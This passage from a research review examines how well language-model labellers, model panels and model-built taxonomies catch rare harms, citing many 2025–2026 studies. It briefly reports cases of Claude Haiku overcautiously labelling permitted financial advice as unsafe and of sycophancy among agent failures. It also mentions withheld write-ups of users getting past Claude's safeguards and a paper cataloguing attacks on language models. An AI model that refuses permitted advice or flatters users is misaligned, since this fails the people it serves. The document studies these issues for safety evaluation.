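The 3,800 human labels cost $316. The full set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28, plus about $6 for filtering, and produced better classifiers in three of four cases, both overall and on the minority hostile class. The exception was german-bert, which did worse. With equal numbers of labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were still slightly better on the hostile class in all four cases.

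Separating the two kinds of error helps reconcile this with Lu and Smith's results. With only 3,800 labels, estimation error is substantial, so a developer who can afford six times as many labels may get a better classifier even if each label is a little worse. The human labels were not especially reliable either. Agreement between workers was 0.43 to 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, and each training label came from only one worker. Using several workers per comment would probably have improved the human-trained classifiers, but it would also have made them more expensive.

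*Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), which studies how to adapt hate-speech classifiers to a new dataset, also found that, for randomly chosen examples, combining model and human labels gave better average results than the same number of human labels alone. In most cases, classifiers trained only on human labels, even 2,000 of them, did worse than the best option that used no human labels. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. A classifier can have a high overall AUC and still rank one uncommon kind of hate too low.

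### What the two-question prompt changed

Hakimi and colleagues attribute much of their success to the prompt, in which they asked the model whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed the group negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The crowdworkers answered the same two questions, because people in an earlier pilot had agreed very poorly when asked for a single verdict.

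When GPT-5.2 also had to give a single verdict, it tended to label a text hostile if it mentioned immigration and had any negative tone. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of these labels had a macro-F1 of 0.703 to 0.710, worse than classifiers trained on human labels in all four cases. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that only the two-question prompt makes the model labels worthwhile. But with all 24,774 single-verdict labels, the classifiers beat the human-trained ones on macro-F1 in three cases and on the hostile class in all four. The two-question prompt was therefore most valuable when there were few labels.

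The two-question prompt also appears to have missed more hostile comments than the single verdict. Of the 5,000 comments that both people and GPT-5.2 labelled, people marked 1,140 (22.8 percent) as hostile. With two questions, GPT-5.2 marked 28.1 percent as hostile and agreed with people on 82.6 percent of the comments. From these figures, we can estimate that it missed about 300 hostile comments, roughly a quarter, and wrongly marked about 570 others. The same calculation for the single verdict gives about 170 misses and 1,030 false alarms. The two-question prompt made fewer errors overall, but a developer who mainly wants to keep harmful examples might prefer the single verdict and have people check what it flags.

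The single-verdict German prompt also makes it harder to blame the Bengali losses on instructions alone. Like the rules in MultiSoc-4D, it required the harmless label for ambiguous or sarcastic comments, yet GPT-5.2 marked too many comments as hostile (30 percent). The comparison isn't exact, because the German prompt also allowed subtle implications to count and included opposition to immigration policy in its definition. Still, it shows that such a rule doesn't necessarily make a model label too few comments as harmful.

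With either prompt, classifiers trained on model labels were still more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, between 2 and 14 percent of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 90 percent. The range was 11 to 30 percent with GPT-5.2's two-question labels and 21 to 39 percent with labels from a large Qwen model. Many moderation systems send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, so reviewers would miss more of these mistakes.

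The test provides limited evidence about rare harms. About a fifth of the test comments were hostile, and people had carefully defined this class before the model labelled anything. The comments had also passed through a filter. Hakimi and colleagues checked 500 of the roughly 252,000 comments that the filter removed and found none that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile. That is reassuring, but zero out of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. The removed comments could therefore include up to about 1,500 hostile ones, in addition to any that GPT-5.2 missed.

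### Models that mark too much

Many recent models apply the minority label too often, the opposite of the error in MultiSoc-4D. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared seven language models with crowd labels on news comments. The crowd labeled 7.6 percent of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22 percent toxic and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27 percent of a smaller sample toxic. Even if Haiku found every comment the crowd labeled toxic, only about 35 percent of its toxic labels could match the crowd's.

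Much of the problem came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word as toxic, and 51 percent of those that used it at least four times. A single crowd rater flagged 6 percent and 10 percent. Haiku flagged a friendly suggestion to read an article, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It also made this kind of mistake on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, which are closer to the data that guardrails use.

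Flagging too many comments can still cause toxic ones to be missed. A developer who sees three times too many flags may keep only the comments with the highest scores. When the number of flags is fixed, every false alarm takes the place of a toxic comment. Yue tested such a limit by letting each model flag only as many comments as the crowd did. All seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" at least three times as often as harmless comments with none.

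*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found a milder version of the same tendency. A model judged 7,838 human-labelled texts written by other language models. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, for a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82.

Even models of the same size can err in opposite directions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models with 7 billion parameters label the same sets of tweets. Zephyr missed 73 percent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. Mistral missed 5 percent of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60 percent of the rest. Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety, one that described the model as a mechanical classifier, and one that asked for reasoning first. None corrected the errors of all three models. Asking for reasoning reduced the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr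 missed from 32 to 20 percent, but slightly increased it for the other two models.

The table compares the share of texts that people and models marked as harmful in these studies.

| Texts and labelling model | Marked by people | Marked by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali comments, average of four models | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| News comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.6% | 22% |
| News comments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.5% | 27% |
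| German comments, GPT-5.2 with two questions | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Tweets (hate speech), Zephyr 7B | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Tweets (hate speech), Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 75.2% |
| Tweets (hate speech), Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's total matches the human one exactly, but only by coincidence. Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed about 68 of these and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285, so the errors cancelled out. Something similar happened in a small sample of the German data, 38 comments about Islam. People marked 66 percent of them as hostile and GPT-5.2 marked 63 percent, but they agreed on only half of the comments. The lack of an item-by-item count in MultiSoc-4D matters because matching totals are no evidence that a model has found the right cases.

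Kotte also found a case in which the models underused the label for a majority class. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent opposed it. Zephyr labelled only 28 percent as opposed, and the other two models labelled 44 percent, because all three overused the label for no clear stance. So a model can underuse a label for reasons unrelated to how common the class is.

### Do models side with majority groups?

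Model labels might also miss uncommon harms by reflecting the views of majority groups, who may not notice abuse aimed at others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four English datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and compared each label with those of individual annotators whose gender, race and education were recorded.

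The differences between groups were small. The estimated probability that a model agreed with an annotator stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group, and the group with the highest agreement varied by dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than group did. This is partly unavoidable, because no single label can match annotators who are split.

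This is good evidence against a strong, general demographic bias in these models, but it reveals little about rare harms. Brown and colleagues sorted people into broad pairs such as white and non-white, so averaging could hide a model's failure to recognise abuse of one small community. They also measured agreement across all texts, most of which do not contain abuse that only a few people would recognise.

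### Which conditions produced losses

The clearest losses occurred where cautious models labelled indirect or ambiguous text, and where small models labelled unbalanced data. The best results came from a strong model that answered concrete questions about one comment at a time, for a class that people had already defined. But the studies differ in language, task and model, so they cannot show how much each condition contributed. The Bengali losses, for example, could be due as much to the language or the spreadsheet format as to the rule about ambiguous comments.

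None of these studies tests a harm that occurs in about one in 10,000 texts. The smallest class with a reported human count was education, a harmless topic, with 10 of the 500 Bengali comments. At 2 percent, it was 200 times as common as such a harm. The expected number of cases of that harm would be 0.05 in the Bengali set and 0.12 in the 1,200 German comments, so neither set would be likely to contain one. Yue's collection of 1.25 million news comments might contain about 125, but its labels record only whether a comment is toxic, so they cannot show whether a model recognised that particular harm.

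In these experiments, models had the most trouble with texts whose meaning was indirect or that people disagreed about, so losses do not necessarily get worse as a harm gets rarer. Unlike the dog-poisoning message, coded abuse of a small community is both rare and hard to recognise, so the existing results give the most reason to expect losses there.

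## Does using several labelling models restore the missing cases?

A panel of labelling models can recover some of the cases that one model misses, depending on how the developer combines their answers. The usual method, a majority vote, makes the loss worse for any harm that each model misses more than half the time. Different models also often make the same mistakes, so a panel recovers fewer cases than it would if their errors were independent.

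### What a vote does to a rare harm

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models catches 40 percent of a rare harm and 90 percent of a common one, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, and makes errors independently of the others. A majority vote then catches 35 percent of the rare cases, because exactly two models flag 28.8 percent (3 × 0.4² × 0.6) and all three flag 6.4 percent (0.4³). At least one model flags 78 percent of the rare cases (1 − 0.6³).

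| Rule for marking a conversation harmful | Rare harm caught | Common harm caught | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 40% | 90% | 10,000 |
| At least two of three models flag it | 35% | 97% | 298 |
| Any of three models flags it | 78% | 99.9% | 29,701 |
| All three models flag it | 6% | 73% | 1 |

The majority vote widens the gap between the two harms even though the models make their errors independently. Voting raises the detection rate for a harm that each model usually catches and lowers it for one that each model usually misses. The gap grows as more models are added. With nine, a majority vote would catch 99.9 percent of the common harm but only 27 percent of the rare one.

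Labelling a conversation as harmful when any one model flags it recovers some of the missing cases, but it triples the false alarms. If there are 100 cases of the rare harm for every million harmless conversations, this rule catches 78 of them and wrongly flags almost 30,000 harmless conversations, while a majority vote catches 35 and wrongly flags about 300. A developer who wants clean labels therefore has a good reason to prefer the majority vote.

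Some developers instead send disagreements to human reviewers, as Mo and colleagues did when their three models gave different labels. In the illustration, reviewers would see most of the rare cases, because the three models would all agree on "harmless" for only 22 percent of them. But reviewers would also have to read nearly 30,000 harmless conversations per million.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) compared similar rules on a different task, in which models judged feedback on 366 incorrect high school programs. The models accepted more than 96 percent of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of invalid ones. Letting a minority of the models veto an output worked better than a majority vote, though the weakness of the individual models still limited it. A correction based on a small set of human labels had at most half the error of the best panel. However, that correction estimates the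 overall share of valid outputs, so a developer could not use it to identify the harmful messages the models had missed.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The arithmetic above assumes that the models' errors are independent. If every model misses the same case, even a rule that accepts a flag from any one model cannot recover it. For example, if all three models take the dog-poisoning message for a question about pest control, it stays labelled "harmless" under every rule.

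In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to study how often models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

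Two models' mistakes overlapped more if the models came from the same company or, on the larger leaderboard, had the same architecture. The mistakes of more accurate models also overlapped more, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities.

Some of this overlap may not come from flaws particular to language models. If a question's official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Overlap can also easily exceed what random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people may choose them too.

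The measure doesn't apply directly to a choice between "harmful" and "harmless", where two models that are both wrong always agree. For such labels, we need to know how often the models are wrong about the same text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items.

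Errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. Kohli converted this into a number of "effective" votes, meaning how many independent votes would carry the same information. For k models with average correlation φ, the formula is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For this panel, that gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 percent. On two other sets of sentence problems, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

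Many of these items are ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable minority reading. But ambiguity is not the main explanation, because effective votes rose only to 2.7 even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that a panel's size matters less than how much its members' errors depend on one another.

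The next table repeats the earlier illustration with a correlation of 0.39. It assumes that all three models give the same answer, right or wrong, in 39 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest. Nobody has shown that this figure applies to rare harms, so the table only shows the effect a correlation of that size would have.

| Rule for marking a conversation harmful | Rare harm caught | Common harm caught | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
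|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three models flag it | 37% | 94% | 4,082 |
| Any of three models flags it | 63% | 96% | 22,018 |
| All three models flag it | 20% | 80% | 3,901 |

Shared errors slightly reduce the share of rare cases that a majority vote loses, because three models that always agreed would catch 40 percent, the same as one model. But they also remove much of the benefit of treating a case as harmful if any model flags it, and they give the majority vote almost fourteen times as many false alarms as independent errors would. If people reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed, 37 percent of the rare cases would be labelled harmless without human review, up from 22 percent.

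A panel might avoid this by including a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as rating essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

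The researchers examined the 84 rating errors in which Jev was most confident. In 96 percent of these cases, a language model had given the same wrong rating, whereas about 50 percent would be expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors. No panel the researchers tested was clearly more accurate than its best member.

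These errors were extreme cases, and many of them may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The overlap across all of Jev's errors was smaller, but still greater than would be expected if the models made errors independently. Shared training material may explain part of the Decider's overlap, since its developers used another OpenAI model to label some of its training data. A guardrail trained on a language model's labels could likewise learn that model's mistakes, and would then be poor at catching them.

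### Similar writing is weaker evidence

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent, and some shared whole phrases. The researchers warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

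Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study compared the models with people, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

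Both studies measured the similarity of generated text, not of harm labels. Two models could write nearly identical metaphors and still disagree about whether a message is a threat. The findings matter more when developers ask several models to write examples of a harm, because the examples may vary less than developers would expect from the number of models. Uncommon variations may still appear, however. About 80 percent of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river, but others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied.

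### Panels that label harmful text

There is less direct evidence on harm labels, and it is less consistent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used six models to label posts about the 2024 US election. It compared three-model majority votes with the majority view of three people on 1,000 posts. The table shows the average recall of those votes for each category. Its last two columns give Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

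| Category | Posts that single models put in it | Recall of three-model vote | Agreement between two models | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 33–59% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Sensationalism | 19–39% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Conspiracy | 17–27% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 4–9% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Satire | 4–8% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The vote missed more than a third of hate speech and half of satire, the two least common categories. It also missed more than a third of sensationalism, which is common, so rarity alone cannot explain the misses. Panels of five agreed with people slightly less than panels of three did.

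The models agreed with one another more than people did in every category. This could mean that the models share an interpretation of each category that people do not share, or that they apply the definitions more consistently than the crowdworkers. The low agreement between people also makes their majority vote an unreliable standard, especially for satire. Wang and colleagues do not report how often all the models missed the same post.

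Models disagree so much on some kinds of harm that shared errors cannot be the main problem there. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether a chatbot's responses were safe. For 56 requests involving violence, crime or similar subjects, agreement on English responses was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha. For 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

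Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe because it held that a chatbot should not give it. The other models mostly labelled it safe, so a majority vote would usually have outvoted Haiku. That would have removed the harm from the data if Haiku was right, but accepting any flag would have filled the data with false alarms if it was wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results cannot show whether Haiku was right. Agreement may also have been higher on violence because the chatbot mostly refused those requests, which made the labelling easier.

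Kotte found that small models erred in opposite directions, which also suggests differences between models. High raw agreement on a rare category is weak evidence that models share errors, because it can arise by chance, as it did for sarcasm in MultiSoc-4D.

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested ways of combining the hate labels that four small models gave to 240,647 web texts. One method marked a text as hateful if at least two models did. Another used existing human-labelled datasets to learn how far to trust each model. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels and tested them on sixteen human-labelled datasets.

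A classifier with 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 56.5 out of 100 with the two-vote labels, 63.1 with the learned weights, and 54.8 with the original human labels alone. The learned weights did better than the two-vote labels despite marking fewer texts as hateful (3,122 against 4,717). A classifier with 14 billion parameters did worse with the two-vote labels than with human labels in English, German and Vietnamese. Dang and colleagues argue that equal votes amplify biases that the models share. The results fit this explanation, but the learned weights may also have helped by correcting for models that flagged too many texts.

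### Making the errors more independent

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's tests. Pairs of models from the same company had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. A panel with only the best model from each company had 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the full panel.

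Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference either. Asking the models to reason first increased the correlation. However, all these prompts asked the same question. Kohli did not test prompts with different examples, which had helped Lu and Smith find a single model's mistakes. Prompts that ask about different aspects of a message might also help. For instance, one could ask whether the message targets a person or animal, and another whether its instructions could cause injury.

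Different training data produced the most encouraging result. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning system in a competition to find harmful tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. For each of four tasks, the team combined nine votes from models fine-tuned on human labels, choosing the models because they made different errors. Some classes were very rare. Calls to subvert the democratic order made up 53 of the training tweets for their task, or 0.3 percent.

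For that task, three of the nine votes came from versions of a model trained only on the uncommon classes. These versions could not output "nothing", the label for harmless tweets, so they shifted the result towards an uncommon class when the other six votes were split. The system reached a macro-F1 of 71.6, the best in the competition. An earlier attempt with a smaller specialist model flagged too many tweets and scored 64.4.

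Adding a specialist did not help on a task about violence, where panels with one scored 50.4 to 51.1 and the winning panel, which had none, scored 54.8. Even where the specialist helped, it could not change the result once five of the other six votes agreed, so it could not recover a tweet that the other models confidently missed. The approach also needs human labels for the rare classes, which a developer who relies on model labels may not have.

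Adding people may bring more independent votes than adding models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate treats people as interchangeable, and a team with similar backgrounds might do worse. Adding one person to a panel of models would not be enough under a majority vote, because three models with the same blind spot would outvote the person who noticed the harm. The developer would have to let that person's flag count without a majority.

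## What is lost when a model also writes the list of harm categories?

Labellers, whether models or people, can usually choose only from the categories on a list, no matter how a developer combines their answers. Some developers now have a language model draft that list from the data, which can reveal harms that experts did not think of. But the usual methods favour large groups of similar examples, so the rarest harms may get no category of their own.

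### How a model builds a taxonomy

First, a model summarises each item in a phrase or a few sentences. Then the model or ordinary software groups similar summaries, and the model names each group. It merges near-duplicates, arranges the groups under broader headings and assigns every item to a category.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built to study how people use the chatbot. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. K-means then picks a set number of centre points and groups each conversation with the nearest one. Claude reads a sample from each group, writes a title and summary for the group, and helps arrange the groups into a hierarchy.

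A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to repeat it often. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 percent in the right broad category, while random guessing would have been right 5 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure suggests there were about 20 categories, averaging nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test is little evidence of how well Clio handles rare topics.

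Rare topics can disappear during grouping even if the system deletes nothing. Suppose a million conversations include 100 about harming animals, and the developer asks for 2,000 groups. The average group would have 500 conversations, so those about poisoning dogs could easily end up in a larger group about garden pests or disputes between neighbours. The model would name that group after its main theme, leaving the dog-poisoning messages in the data but without a category. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means can group rare, outlying topics badly and that a broad title can hide an important subtopic.

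### Minimum group sizes and privacy

In its standard form, Clio also deliberately removes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's public announcement of the system, explains that rare topics might be specific to individuals and so could expose them. Anthropic's definition of private information also covers small communities and organisations, such as a village of 100 people.

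Clio deliberately gives up some detail to protect privacy, a limitation that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Suppose a system samples 250,000 conversations and drops groups with fewer than 50. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, so the system would drop it even if it grouped every case correctly. Finer grouping makes this worse, because a harm with 80 cases would be kept as one group but dropped if the system split it into two groups of 40.

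In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. In a privacy audit of the results, described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any users but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, which will protect people better but also hide more uncommon topics.

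Staff also reviewed the groups before release and redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of them in each study. Some of the affected groups described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. There is good reason to withhold these descriptions, but a harm taxonomy built from the published groups would omit those methods.

Clio does not apply the minimum sizes when Anthropic's safety team uses it for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The privacy trade-off therefore mainly affects outsiders. But the team still depends on the grouping step, and could overlook a rare harm inside a large group with a harmless title.

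### Caps on what the model sees

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit posts to build a taxonomy of harms from AI products. A small Gemini model read 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and picked out about 575,000 that described a harm. The model summarised these posts and extracted 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks". It then merged the concepts in batches of 200, over several rounds, until 43,000 remained.

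The researchers ranked the merged concepts by the number of posts behind them and gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt. They asked it for a two-level hierarchy with two to eight subcategories under each category. The result has 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

The cap removed the least common concepts, about 23,000 in all and more than half of the total. It was there because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many of the removed concepts were probably noise or unusual wordings of common complaints. But any harm that only a few people had described would also have been removed, so the model could not make a category for it.

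The model may also have been biased toward giving each category the same number of subcategories. Eleven of the 12 categories have exactly four, and the other has three, although the prompt allowed up to eight. Harms are unlikely to divide so evenly. If a category had six distinct kinds of harm, the model might have left out two, most likely the smallest.

The first filter had already rejected some posts that described harms. Rowe and colleagues report a recall of 0.97 for this filter, based on 50 posts that it kept and 50 that it rejected. Their figures imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts described a harm. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 such posts and its recall was closer to 0.80. That estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true recall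 could be well above or below it.

### Instructions to merge

Merging is necessary because people describe the same thing in many ways, but the instructions for it can work against small categories. For example, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified what went wrong in 3,211 debates in which groups of AI agents reached a wrong answer. These are failures of reasoning and teamwork, not harms, but someone could build a harm taxonomy in the same way.

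The researchers set six broad categories, and models proposed and sorted the finer ones. When a group of items did not fit any existing label, the researchers told a model to review it and leave it unlabeled if it was mixed, vague or "too small to support a label". In the next prompt, they told the model to add a new label only if several groups supported it, and not to keep "tiny one-off labels". When the model later divided large categories into smaller ones, the prompt also banned "other" and "unknown".

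These instructions suit a readable account of common failures, but in a harm taxonomy they could remove the categories that a developer has the fewest other ways of finding. Some rare categories still made the final list, including sycophancy, which the model found in only one debate, and refusal to revise an answer, which it found in five.

Pitre and colleagues also tested the list against people's judgement. Before seeing the list, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong. They described errors that fitted one of the list's specific labels 93.4 percent of the time and one of its broad categories 98.1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the list covers most failures people notice, although 200 debates would contain few examples of the rarest ones.

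The researchers then measured how many debates they needed to find all 26 of the most specific labels. The table shows their results and the chance that a random sample would include a failure that appears in five debates or in only one.

| Debates sampled | Share of the 26 labels found | Chance of including a failure found in five debates | Chance of including a failure found in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
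| 50 | 80.8% | 8% | 2% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 28% | 6% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 57% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 99% | 62% |
| 3,211 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who stopped at 500 debates would have nearly all the labels but would probably miss a failure that happened only once. The share of labels found must reach 100 percent with the full data, because the researchers counted only labels in the finished taxonomy. The curve therefore cannot show how many kinds of failure the merging removed, or how many never occurred in these debates.

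A quality score can penalize rare categories. One score that Pitre and colleagues took from earlier work on taxonomies credits a category only if it covers at least 5 percent of the data. In this dataset that means about 161 debates, and 71 percent of the categories passed. A category for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could never pass, so a developer who tried to raise this score would delete it.

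### Lesser-known items and catch-all categories

The most direct evidence that models overlook uncommon items comes from computer security. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the names of attacks on language models from 932 research papers. The model also did most of the classification, but the researchers designed the hierarchy of categories. The study therefore tests extraction and classification, not a taxonomy that a model wrote alone.

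In a spot check, the model found 76 of 85 mentions of attacks (89 percent), and everything it extracted was correct. The nine it missed were mainly lesser-known attacks. Because the sample was small, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 94 percent, and nine misses are too few to measure how much worse the model does on obscure attacks. A model might also treat the name of an attack in a paper differently from a harm in a conversation.

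Uncommon items would be lost more often than common ones even if the model missed mentions at random. Suppose it independently has an 11 percent chance of missing each mention. An attack mentioned once then has an 11 percent chance of dropping out of the data, compared with about 0.1 percent for an attack mentioned three times. One attack in the study appeared in 376 papers, so almost any extraction method would have found it. If the model caught only 70 percent of mentions of obscure attacks, it would miss 30 percent of those mentioned once.

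A taxonomy builder has to merge different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues found one widely studied attack under 29 names, and they reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. They compiled more than 50 groups of name variants by hand and wrote rules to stop a general category's name from absorbing a specific attack. A developer who left all the merging to a model would not have these safeguards.

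Still, 60 of the 507 categories had become catch-alls that each took in ten or more distinct attacks, and the largest took in 126. People had designed the categories, so the model was not the only cause. Human reviewers checked 200 of the model's classifications and judged 92 percent of them correct, but placing an attack in a catch-all would count as correct if no better category existed. A model can therefore assign attacks accurately to a list of categories that hides most of the differences between those attacks.

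Even so, removing catch-all options can do more damage than keeping them. Anthropic warns users of Insights that if a prompt makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The resulting groups overstate how common and serious problems are. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option. Without one, a taxonomy could fill up with trivial or imaginary harms.

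Iyer and colleagues also wrote 106 categories, about a fifth of the total, for attacks that none of the 932 papers mentioned. They drew these from other security literature and from reasoning about what an attacker might try. A model that grouped only the attacks in the papers could not have produced them.

### Harms that expert lists leave out

Model-built taxonomies can also add categories of harm. Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. Two researchers judged that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems.

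Some posts did cover the missing topics, but too few for those topics to get their own categories. The same was true of the gaps in the partly covered risks. For example, the taxonomy includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. Reddit users mostly write about their own lives, so some of these gaps reflect the source more than the method. But ranking concepts by the number of posts also guarantees that a rare and very serious harm will rank below a common annoyance. The most frequent category, user frustration, applied to 45 percent of the posts. The model had rated how severe each poster seemed to consider the harm, so the researchers could have included severity in the ranking.

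The Reddit taxonomy also includes harms that the MIT list does not, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too early. One subcategory covers grief after a company changes or withdraws an AI companion. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed, yet about 8,500 posts described this grief. The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The study cost about $3,500 in model fees, so a company could repeat it every few months and notice such a change much sooner than a committee would.

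Grief over a lost companion was not on the expert lists, but it was not rare, appearing in 1.5 percent of the posts. The method seems to work well for new harms that many people discuss and poorly for harms that few people mention, whether new or old.

Clio has also found unlisted problems. Grouping conversations across accounts revealed a network using Claude to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Both problems were patterns across many conversations, which is what Clio looks for.

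The strongest evidence for model-built lists comes from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), in which models derived a list of failures from records of AI agents at work, with no categories written by hand. On records that experts had labelled, models agreed with the experts more when using the derived list (a kappa of 0.68) than when using the dataset's own hand-made list (0.52). Lists for six fields shared only about 14 percent of their categories, which suggests that a general list written in advance would miss many field-specific failures.

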